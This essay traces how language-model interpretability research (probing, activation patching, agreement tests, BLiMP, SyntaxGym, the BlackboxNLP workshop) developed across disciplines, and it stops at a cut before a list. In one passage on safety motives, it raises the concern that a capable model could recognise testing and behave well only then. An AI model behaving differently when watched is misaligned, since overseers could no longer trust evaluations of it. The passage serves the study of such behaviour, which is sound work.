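# How interpretability research formed across disciplines, and what that means for coordinating alignment research

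## Interpretability, alignment and what makes a field cumulative

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs, by studying its behaviour or its internals. Much of it concerns language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Linguists, psychologists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers have all studied these models, and from about 2021 a community motivated by AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) took up similar questions. Some results spread between these groups, but many did not. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, newer researchers have often reinvented older methods, rediscovered old findings and repeated old debates. What helped these groups build on one another's work, and what stopped them? The answer matters for research on AI alignment, which tries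 to make AI systems pursue what they should, because that research now faces similar divisions.

### Language models and their activations

A language model is a neural network that estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, given the text so far. Developers train it on a large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to reduce its errors. Nobody writes grammar rules into the network, so whatever it has learned about grammar is in the weights, and researchers can tell very little from looking at the weights directly.

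Activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations differ for every sentence. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each word position has its own list of numbers, a vector, and every layer of the network adds something to it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

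$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attn stands for attention, which mostly moves information from one word position to another. An attention layer has several "heads" that do this in parallel. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention's output has been added. Because each layer only adds to the vector, researchers can break the result into the contributions of single components. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives this as one reason transformers are well suited to this kind of analysis.

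### Three ways to study a model

The easiest approach is to study only a model's behaviour. To test whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, a researcher can give it sentences with plural subjects and see which verb form it prefers. This works on any model, including one whose internals the researcher cannot see. But two models can give identical answers through different computations, and one may rely on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input.

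Researchers can also probe a model's activations, which means training a small classifier to test whether some piece of information can be read from them. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes the usual method, which is to freeze the model, run it on text that people have already annotated (with parts of speech, for example), record the activations, and train the classifier to recover the annotations. In one of the paper's examples, Shi and colleagues in 2016 probed two translation systems, English to French and English to German. They found a good deal of syntax in the activations, with local detail in the lower layer and more abstract information in the upper one.

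A successful probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov and Glass cite a translation study in which a classifier recovered the tense from the system's internal sentence vectors about 90% of the time, yet the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. Some of the tense information in the vectors evidently didn't reach the output.

A probe also needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each item, or "feature", stands for. The motive is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so neurons make poor units of explanation. In its standard form, training minimises

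$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $z$ lists the strength of each feature and $D$ rebuilds the vector from those strengths. The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A feature that looks meaningful may still play no part in the model's computation; Barez and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that this is true of many of them.

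To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they replace part of a model's internal activity with its value from another input and see whether the output changes. Suppose a model has read "the key" in one run and "the keys" in another. If copying one component's activations from the second run into the first changes the predicted verb from "is" to "are", that component carries information about number that the output depends on. In an early, related intervention, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) probed a language model for the number of the subject and, where the probe was wrong, nudged the model's hidden state towards the right answer. The model's verb agreement improved, and the effect lasted through the rest of the sentence. However, Belinkov and Glass point out that the study did not report how the nudging affected the model's overall quality.

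Interventions are also the main evidence for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour, usually drawn as a graph of components with arrows for the information passed between them. The standard example is the induction head. Given "ABABA", a model can predict "B" because some attention heads locate an earlier "A" while others attend to whatever followed it. Even this well-studied circuit explains only part of how the model gets from input to output. As Saphra and Wiegreffe observe, it doesn't explain how the model detects the repeating pattern.

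### Analysis before 2016

All three approaches predate modern language models. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to form the English past tense, and tracked its performance during training to model how children learn to do the same. They also built a version with eight input units and eight output units, small enough to describe completely.

A year later, *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) presented NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units (units between input and output) that converted seven-letter windows of text into speech sounds. Terrence Sejnowski worked in a biophysics department and Charles Rosenberg in a cognitive science laboratory, and they studied the network much as a neuroscientist might study a piece of tissue. When they added random noise to its weights, its performance declined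 gradually, and no single unit proved essential. They also clustered the hidden activations and found that networks with quite different weights grouped letters and sounds in similar ways. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (Rosenberg, 1987) used factor analysis to study how the network represented letters and sounds.

The best-known of these studies is by Jeffrey Elman, who worked in cognitive science and linguistics at San Diego. Linguists had long argued that word order in languages like English reflects an abstract underlying structure. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) tested how much of that structure a network could learn from word order alone. The network had 150 hidden units and a memory of its own previous state. Elman trained it only to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, built from a 29-word vocabulary. Each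 word was represented by an arbitrary code that carried no information about its meaning or part of speech.

After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden activation vector for each of its 27,354 words. He averaged the vectors for each distinct word and clustered the averages. The clusters separated nouns from verbs. The nouns divided further into animate and inanimate, and the verbs by whether they took an object.

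In a footnote, Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out a problem with this. The hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow similar words, so their average activations might look alike as a by-product of the method. Zhang and Bowman found a similar problem 28 years later, when they probed untrained networks with random weights and could still recover parts of speech quite accurately. They attributed this to the hidden state, which records nearby words even in a random network. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) concluded that a successful probe does not prove that a model has learned syntax, since the probe itself may be doing the learning.

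The early work appeared in machine learning venues as well as psychology journals. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland presented *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), which used Elman's design, at a machine learning conference. They trained the network on strings from a small artificial grammar and clustered its activations at several points in training. Elman's follow-up on sentences with embedded clauses, *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*. Other researchers continued with similar analyses, including some in the 1990s who extracted explicit rule systems from trained networks. Yet *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016), which applied such methods to newer networks, still remarked that computational linguists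 had done much less of this work.

### What each discipline wanted

Linguists and psycholinguists, who study how people learn and process language, had much the same interest as Elman. A network that learns grammatical agreement from text alone is relevant to arguments about what a learner must already have before learning a language.

Engineers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for human language, were motivated partly by losing a way to inspect their systems. Their older systems used features that people had chosen, such as word classes and syntactic categories, and in principle one could see how much weight the system gave to each. Neural networks replaced these with a single model that maps text to output. Much of the analysis that Belinkov and Glass survey tried to find the old categories inside the new systems. The first BlackboxNLP workshop,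 in 2018, drew on machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience.

Interpretability research drew both methods and curiosity from neuroscience. Sparse autoencoders descend from 1990s work that broke natural images into a few basic elements and compared those elements with the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Artificial networks also appeal to people used to studying brains because researchers can record every unit and alter any of them.

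Safety researchers had a different reason to look inside models. They worry that a capable model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, in which case good test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Examining its internals might reveal what its outputs conceal. The same finding can therefore matter more to some researchers than to others. A probe that recovers grammatical number from a small network may greatly interest a linguist but hardly interest a safety researcher, unless the method also works for something like deception.

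### Four checks for a cumulative field

In a cumulative field, researchers find, check and build on earlier results, whoever produced them. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1978) complained that large parts of his discipline were not cumulative. He wrote that in developed sciences a theory either becomes part of accepted knowledge or is refuted by evidence, while in the "soft" areas of psychology theories "just slowly fade away". His example was "level of aspiration", which was common in the journals when he was a student around 1940 and had almost vanished from the textbooks by the 1970s, though nobody had refuted it.

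Meehl's complaint suggests four questions about a field: whether the people who need a result find it, whether others replicate it, whether anyone can compare the methods, and whether researchers abandon claims shown to be wrong.

Results are harder to find when researchers use different terms for the same method. Alishahi and colleagues counted four names for what is now usually called probing: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding. A newcomer who searches for one may miss work under the others. Newcomers may also miss older work because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note, popular tutorials from the safety-motivated community often begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022. This leaves out most of the probing literature and all of Elman's work.

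Replication can mean re-running the original code or testing the claim with new experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that re-ran interpretability studies by people and by AI agents. Many runs failed for mundane reasons, such as missing software packages. The re-run of an AI agent's study of how a model produces acronyms was more instructive. It found a circuit that overlapped with the original, but it did not reproduce the score meant to show how well the circuit matched the model. The score was 0.72 where the original was 0.66, and the discrepancy recurred in all three evaluation runs. *Mechanist* (2026) reports a test of the second kind, in which AI systems received only a claim from each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code, and had to design their own experiments. The published scores rate how sound those experiments were, not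 how many of the 16 claims held up.

Comparing methods requires common terms and a common standard of success. Barez and colleagues find that researchers use "feature" and "concept" inconsistently and often accept an explanation because it seems plausible. Showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it, but researchers can use the same label for both. If two teams test their methods on different behaviours and choose their own measures, nobody can say which method is better.

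Finding an error is not enough to correct it, because the original claim stays in circulation if nobody reads the failed replication. Machine learning researchers have tried several ways to correct the record, including a reproducibility challenge attached to a major conference in 2018 and workshops in 2020 where authors could correct their own papers. *Position* (2025) argues that these efforts are not enough and that conferences should open a regular track for refutations and critiques.

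Growth alone does not make a field cumulative. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In a subject with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. In a subject with 100,000 papers a year, the correlation was 0.74. Between the same two sizes, the share of new papers that displaced earlier work, as judged from citations, fell from 49% to 13%. Citations are a rough guide to progress, and the study could not exclude other causes, but the results show that publishing more papers need not bring new ideas to prominence.

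Agreement can also mislead. Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that researchers may reach a consensus because they share a bias or a common foe. A consensus deserves trust when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and Miller gives three conditions for that: the members share standards, several lines of evidence appear to converge, and the group is socially diverse. People who all learned a method from the same tutorials could easily agree on its merits with neither converging evidence nor social diversity.

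### Why alignment research raises the same question

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what it should, though researchers disagree about what exactly is aligned and to what. Alignment research tries to make systems aligned and to test whether they are, and interpretability is one of its tools. Coordination has become a question now because AI systems are growing more capable and autonomous while safety researchers pursue quite different programmes. Even among interpretability researchers concerned with safety, Barez and colleagues describe some who want usable interventions soon, without fully understanding the model, and others who want a complete causal account first. Many in both groups have assumed that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues find that this assumption is largely untested. A test that convinced both groups would need results that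 each could find, repeat and compare with its own.

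## Test sentences that linguists, psychologists and engineers could share

Elman trained networks on small artificial languages, which left open how much grammar a network could learn from ordinary text. By 2016 researchers could train networks on millions of words from Wikipedia, and they tested the networks with a kind of sentence that psycholinguists had used to study speech errors. English speakers sometimes say "the keys to the cabinet is" instead of "are", because the singular noun next to the verb interferes with the plural subject. The psychologists Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller studied these errors in 1991.

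### The agreement test

Suppose a language model has read "The keys to the cabinet". Of the probabilities it now gives to possible next words, the researcher looks up only two, and counts the model as right if

$$P(\text{are} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet}) > P(\text{is} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet}).$$

The test compares the probabilities of two verbs, and neither has to be the most likely next word. The verbs differ only in number and follow the same words, so most other influences on their probabilities cancel out. But "is" is more common than "are", which still affects the comparison, so a test set needs both singular and plural subjects.

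The word "cabinet" makes the test much harder. In "The keys are", a model can succeed just by learning that plural verbs tend to follow plural nouns. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the rule "agree with the most recent noun" gives the wrong answer. The model has to identify the noun that heads the subject, which depends on sentence structure rather than word order. Psycholinguists call a noun like "cabinet", which comes between the head noun and the verb and has the opposite number from the head noun, an attractor.

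Here are five invented examples, with invented probabilities:

| Beginning of sentence | P(is) | P(are) | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | 0.12 | 0.01 | yes |
| The keys | 0.02 | 0.09 | yes |
| The key to the cabinets | 0.03 | 0.05 | no |
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.04 | 0.07 | yes |
| The keys to the cabinet by the door | 0.06 | 0.04 | no |

This imaginary model gets three of the five sentences right, an accuracy of 60%. It is right on both sentences without an attractor, but on only one of the three with attractors. Most sentences in real text have no attractor, so a model like this could score very well on a random sample even if it had learned little about sentence structure.

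### A negative result and its revision

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) ran the test on a large scale. Tal Linzen and Emmanuel Dupoux worked in cognitive science laboratories in Paris, and Yoav Goldberg in a computer science department in Israel. They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs and kept 90% of them for testing, so that even rare constructions would appear often enough. Their network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which adds gates to Elman's design to control what the network remembers.

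They first trained the LSTM directly on the task, which was to read a sentence up to the verb and guess whether the verb was singular or plural. It was wrong only 0.83% of the time, but a comparison network that saw just the common nouns was wrong only 4.2% of the time, so most of the sentences required very little syntax. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the LSTM's error rate rose to about 6%, and with four attractors it reached 17.6%. The LSTM had still clearly learned something about structure, since a nouns-only network got as many as 84% of the four-attractor sentences wrong.

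An LSTM language model, trained only to predict the next word, made eight times as many errors overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. To check whether their network was simply too small, Linzen and colleagues also tested a Google language model with about a billion parameters, then the state of the art. A single attractor raised its error rate to 28.5%. They concluded that networks do not learn agreement from predicting words and need direct training on grammar.

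That conclusion lasted less than two years. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), including Linzen, repeated the test with better-tuned LSTMs. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model may choose the plural verb because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, so the team replaced the content words of each test sentence, such as nouns and verbs, with random words of the same grammatical form. The resulting sentences were nonsense, like Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so meaning was no help. Each test sentence also had at least three words between the two agreeing words. The networks were trained only to predict words, on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language.

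| Language | Original sentences | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on nonsense versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones in the same test, only about three points above the networks. The English results are the weakest evidence because they come from 41 sentences with two difficult constructions. But the team also tested their English network on the 2016 sentences, where it did far better than the earlier language models and came close to the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained specifically for the task. The team credited careful tuning but did not identify which change made the difference.

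This work did well on the four checks for a cumulative field. The second team found the first result, reran it on the original data and corrected it in print. A third team, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), then checked the correction in *Under the Hood*. They downloaded the English network, which scored 78.1% on the original sentences and 70.7% on the nonsense ones, about three points below the published figures. They could not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the published figures are averages over five networks.

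### Basque verbs and missing objects

Several papers at the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018 extended the method. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg, 2018) applied it to Basque, where a verb agrees with its subject, object and indirect object. Basque also marks the subject of "she sees them" differently from the subject of "she sleeps", and the common ending *-ak* can mark either a singular subject of the first kind or a plural object. Ravfogel and colleagues trained an LSTM directly on the task, as in the first English experiment. It correctly identified whether a subject of the first kind was singular or plural 87.1% of the time, while English networks had exceeded 99% on ordinary sentences.

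Part of this gap comes from the task. Basque speakers often leave the subject out, and then the network has to predict its number from context. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore designed a second task, in which they stripped the case endings from the nouns and had the network restore them. The verb still provided the necessary information, but the network made many mistakes. It did worse when the verb nearest to a noun was not the one the noun belonged to, which suggests that it relied partly on closeness. The researchers warned against drawing conclusions about networks in general from a handful of languages.

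*What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018) tests a subtler piece of grammar. In "I know what the mechanic repaired on Monday", the verb "repaired" has no object after it, and the word "what" makes this acceptable. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty position the gap. To learn this dependency, a network has to link the filler to the position where the object is missing.

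Their measure was surprisal, which psycholinguists use because it predicts how long people take to read a word:

$$S(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding words}).$$

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. Each test item came in four versions, with or without a filler and with or without a gap. The sentences and numbers below are invented, but follow the same design:

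| Version | Sentence | Surprisal at "on" |
|---|---|---|
| a: no filler, no gap | I know that the mechanic repaired the car on Monday | 4 bits |
| b: filler, no gap | I know what the mechanic repaired the car on Monday | 5 bits |
| c: no filler, gap | I know that the mechanic repaired on Monday | 11 bits |
| d: filler, gap | I know what the mechanic repaired on Monday | 6 bits |

If the network has learned the dependency, a filler should make a missing object less surprising and a present object more surprising. Wilcox and colleagues combined the two effects into one number, $(S_b - S_a) - (S_d - S_c)$, which here is $1 - (-5) = 6$ bits. A value of zero would mean the network had learned no connection between "what" and the gap.

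They ran this on two existing models, the Google model from the 2016 study and the English network of Gulordava and colleagues. Both connected fillers with gaps in several positions, even when many words separated the two. They also tested "islands", parts of a sentence where English does not allow gaps. For example, "I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed on the shelf" is ungrammatical because the gap is inside the "after" clause. Both models predicted gaps much less strongly in most kinds of island, but neither learned that a gap cannot be inside a subject. The Google model did no better overall, although it was trained on ten times as much data.

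*What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) tested whether the networks lose all earlier information once they enter a complicated clause, by checking whether a different expectation, about gender, survived inside islands. It did to some extent, so the networks were specifically blocking gaps.

### BLiMP and SyntaxGym

By this time the studies were hard to compare. Another team had tested networks on similar sentences and concluded that the networks had not learned island constraints. Wilcox and colleagues attributed the disagreement to experimental design, since the other team had measured the probability of a question mark at the end of the sentence. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) complained that every study used its own metrics and covered only a few constructions, and they created *BLiMP* (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs) to fix this.

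A minimal pair is two sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. Linguists wrote templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Twenty people checked a sample from each set, and their majority vote agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time. The human score was the rate at which individuals agreed with it, 88.6%. GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, scored 81.5% and the LSTM 69.8%. A simple model based only on five-word sequences scored 61.2%, so a score in the sixties does not show that a model has learned grammar.

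The LSTM was again the network of Gulordava and colleagues. It scored 46.6% on BLiMP's island sentences, slightly below chance, although Wilcox and colleagues had found it sensitive to several kinds of island. The two tests cover different islands and measure different things. Wilcox and colleagues tested whether an island weakens the link between filler and gap, while BLiMP compares the probabilities of two whole sentences. Evidently, we can't say whether this network has learned about islands without specifying the measure.

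The other large collection stayed closer to psycholinguistics. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) assembled 34 sets of hand-written tests, 33 of them from earlier studies. They compared surprisal at one critical point in each sentence, and most tests required several predictions to hold at once. One set uses "garden-path" sentences such as "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers stumble at "found" because they have taken "kicked" as the main verb. To pass, a model must assign lower surprisal to "found" when "forgotten" replaces "kicked", and also when the sentence begins "The child who was kicked". Adding "who was" must also reduce surprisal less with "forgotten", which can't be mistaken for the main verb. Random guessing would score about 25% across the collection.

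Hu and colleagues found that perplexity, the standard engineering measure of how well a model predicts text, was a poor guide to these syntax scores. Models that received explicit sentence structure during training predicted text less well than an ordinary LSTM but did better on syntax. Gulordava and colleagues had earlier found that networks with better perplexity also did better on agreement. The two results are compatible because Gulordava and colleagues compared LSTMs with one another, while Hu and colleagues compared different designs.

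Gauthier, Hu and colleagues (2020) turned the collection into a public website, *SyntaxGym*. They argued that the work required skill in both designing controlled experiments and running large models, an unusual combination. On the site, linguists could write tests in a browser form and engineers could submit models, without either having to do the other's part. The site then ran every test on every model. The team also released software for rerunning the tests elsewhere, because small differences in how programs split text into tokens had made results hard to reproduce.

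Other researchers built on both collections. *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (2021) adapted 11 of the English SyntaxGym sets to Spanish and added 15 new ones. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) combined BLiMP with similar collections for Chinese and German. BLiMP is also part of general engineering evaluations such as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which compares models on a wide range of tests.

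*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP because its templates produce sentences that are structurally repetitive and often implausible. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the objection about implausibility, arguing that if both sentences of a pair are equally odd, the difference between them still comes from grammar. Repetitiveness remains a problem because 1,000 pairs from one template are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent sentences.

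### Probing and the problem of the untrained network

All these tests treat the model as a black box. Researchers turned to probing to find where a network stores whether the subject is singular or plural. Alishahi and colleagues trace probing's four names to four separate papers published within about two years, including Alishahi's earlier work on speech.

Giulianelli and colleagues applied the method to subject-verb agreement and won the workshop's best paper award. They recorded the activations of Gulordava's English network at every word from the subject to the verb and trained a separate probe for each position. They tested each probe at all the other positions, a technique from brain research. If the network stored "plural" in the same way throughout, a probe from one position would work at the rest. Probes from the words between the subject and the verb worked at one another's positions,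 but probes from the subject and the verb transferred poorly. The network apparently stores number in one form at the subject and in another, more stable form over the words that follow, until the verb.

Giulianelli and colleagues also compared sentences that the network got right with sentences that it got wrong. In the wrong ones, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, so they nudged the network's state towards the right answer at that point. The network's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense sentences, which is evidence that it used the information the probes had found. To check for the side effects that Belinkov and Glass asked about, they compared perplexity on a small set of sentences and saw no strong change, but they printed figures for only one sentence.

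Most probing studies relied on the probe's accuracy alone, without any intervention. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) showed how misleading that could be. They probed LSTMs for parts of speech and for "supertags", which describe a word's role in the sentence in much finer detail. Probe accuracy on an untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained network for parts of speech and within 8 for supertags.

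Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was picking out the neighbouring words and memorising which labels usually go with them. To test this, they cut the probe's training data to 1%. Accuracy on the untrained network fell below a baseline that gives each word its most common label, while accuracy on the best trained network fell only 2 points for parts of speech. They also trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and these did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. Training had therefore taught the networks real syntax, but much less than the usual accuracy figures suggested.

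John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a general remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives every distinct word a random label and keeps it the same throughout, so that "table" might be class 7 wherever it occurs. The labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Researchers then report

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

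A hypothetical probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, which suggests that its 97% comes mostly from memorizing labels. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were about as accurate as more powerful ones on parts of speech, and more selective.

The remedy also had critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations, which counts the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that its own method scored 74.5% on a control task, which made the method look like the least selective probe in the paper, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that a model's activations cannot help with random labels.

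Still, the control became routine. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to models that write out their reasoning. Its probes predict from a hidden state whether activation patching with that state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers gave all states at the same position the same random label and measured how much better the real probe did than one trained on those labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar control, and Barez and colleagues teach the method in their survey for safety researchers. People who attended the same conferences had exposed a flaw in their most popular method and published a fix within about a year, and the fix later reached another community.

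### Agreement data as a boundary object

Sociologists of science call something that several groups share in this way a "boundary object". Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989, in a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley where amateur collectors, trappers and professional biologists handled the same specimens but wanted different things from them. Each group can use a boundary object in its own way, without agreeing with the others on what it means, while the object remains recognisably the same thing.

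Agreement data fit this description fairly well. They were stable. Later teams reused the 2016 sentences, and the filler-gap study, BLiMP and SyntaxGym all used the 2018 English network. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) still uses it, partly because its training text is public. Each field also used the data differently. Linguists used agreement to test whether a learner needs built-in grammatical structure, psycholinguists could compare a network's mistakes with people's, and engineers got a score that perplexity did not give them. The researchers also disagreed about what the probabilities meant. Warstadt and colleagues took a preference for the acceptable sentence as indirect evidence of linguistic knowledge, whereas Wilcox and colleagues declined to treat probabilities as judgements of grammaticality.

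The fit is worse in one respect, because Star and Griesemer's groups were largely separate, while many of the researchers here belonged to two fields at once. Linzen worked on both the original study and its revision, and linguists and computer scientists at the same university created BLiMP. Researchers who worked in both fields may have helped those fields cooperate as much as the shared test sentences did. SyntaxGym was the clearest attempt to let strangers cooperate through tests alone, but its team supplied the first tests by collecting them from earlier research.

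### Do the results matter for linguistics?

Many linguists have argued that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules of grammar, and so must be born with some knowledge of how languages work. Island constraints are a favourite example. Wilcox and colleagues took their results as evidence against this argument, because an LSTM, which has no obvious preference for hierarchical structure, learned several of these constraints from text.

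In a 2019 debate in the journal *Language*, the linguist Joe Pater argued that generative linguistics and neural network research had both begun in the 1950s and would gain from joining forces. Linzen replied that linguists could supply controlled tests, while networks could show what a learner can pick up without particular innate constraints. Iris Berent and Gary Marcus objected that this could not succeed unless the networks had structured representations of the kind linguists propose. Chomsky and two co-authors later went further, arguing that language models can learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as real ones, so we can't learn about people from their success. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim by training GPT-2 models on distorted versions of English, which the models learned less well than ordinary English.

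Richard Futrell, who co-wrote the filler-gap study, and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2025 that language models are working examples of how a system can acquire grammar from use, with degrees of acceptability in place of strict rules, but that they do not replace linguistic theory. This middle position seems about right for the positive results. If a network learns a constraint from text, the text contains enough evidence for some learner, however children learn it. Negative results support much weaker conclusions because better tuning can reverse them, as it did the 2016 conclusion about language models.

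The amount of text remains the strongest objection. Wilcox and colleagues conceded that their models had read far more than a child hears, and the Google model had trained on about a billion words. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence, or on at most 10 million in a stricter track. The test includes BLiMP. In the first round, the best entries gained most from changes to the model's design, while ordering the text from easy to hard to imitate childhood mostly helped little. Later rounds added a track for images and text in 2024 and one for models that learn through interaction in 2025. A good BabyLM score counters the objection about quantity, but much of the training text is still written language, which young children do not learn from.

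## How a workshop became a conference track

The agreement tests came from researchers who had trained in different fields and would not normally have gone to the same conferences. From 2018 many of them met at BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on analysing neural language models, held alongside a large NLP conference. In 2020 the main NLP conferences added a track for papers on this kind of analysis.

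### What a venue does

A research venue gathers an audience, selects papers through reviewers, gives authors credit that employers recognise, and sets norms for what a good paper contains. An outlet that only publishes, such as a preprint server, does much less. Anyone can post a manuscript there, but it may find no readers. A community is people who read one another's work and train one another's students. It can have several venues or none, and people from different communities can attend the same venue for years without reading each other's work.

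BlackboxNLP offers some of these services separately. Its *Call for Papers* (2026) invites papers of up to eight pages and two-page abstracts. Reviewers judge the papers without knowing who wrote them. Accepted papers go into the ACL's permanent archive and can't be published elsewhere. Abstracts may describe unfinished work or a study that has already appeared in another venue. They get researchers an audience but no place in the proceedings. Psychology and linguistics departments tend to reward journal articles, so an abstract may suit their members better. The organisers also set norms, most recently with a special track for papers that repeat established results.

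The workshop also includes papers already accepted to Findings, the ACL's series for papers that conference reviewers consider good enough to publish but that don't get a place in the main proceedings. The BlackboxNLP programme had 28 of these in 2022 and another 19 in 2023. The papers were already published, and the workshop gave their authors people to discuss them with.

### The first workshop

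Tal Linzen, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in Brussels on 1 November 2018, as part of EMNLP, one of the two leading NLP conferences alongside the ACL's annual meeting. Alishahi and colleagues reported 75 submissions, though the preface to the BlackboxNLP (2018) proceedings gives 76. More than 600 conference attendees signed up. Amazon and the cognitive science department at Johns Hopkins University, where Linzen worked, sponsored the workshop.

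The organisers wanted to attract several disciplines, and they reported that NLP, computer vision, speech processing, formal linguistics and psycholinguistics were among those represented. Leila Wehbe of Carnegie Mellon University gave an invited talk on how human brains and artificial networks represent language, but few neuroscientists attended.

Alishahi and colleagues ended by saying they wanted an agreed way to evaluate methods of analysis. Many authors had only checked whether their results looked plausible. Some had asked people to rate a model's explanations, but people may find an explanation reasonable even when the model reached its answer in some other way. The organisers also wanted standard datasets and shared tasks, public competitions where teams run their methods on the same data, and they hoped more neuroscientists would join.

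The agreement sentences were already becoming a standard dataset. The 2025 edition included a shared task on methods for finding circuits, seven years after the organisers first asked for one.

### The track and the workshop after 2020

A conference track is a set of submissions on one subject, usually with its own chairs and reviewers. Interpretability papers had appeared at the main conferences before they had their own track. Hewitt and Liang, for example, presented their control tasks at EMNLP in 2019. But authors had to submit such papers under another heading, such as machine learning or semantics, and hope for reviewers who would value an analysis that didn't improve any system. The track made such reviewers easier to find, and a main-conference paper generally helps its author more in the job market than a workshop paper.

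The workshop's 75 submissions, two years before the track began, were good evidence of demand. It's harder to say whether the workshop caused the track, because interest in the subject was growing anyway. The workshop and the track do attract the same kind of work. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) used BlackboxNLP papers as extra examples to train a program that recognises papers belonging to the track.

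The workshop itself has stayed about the same size:

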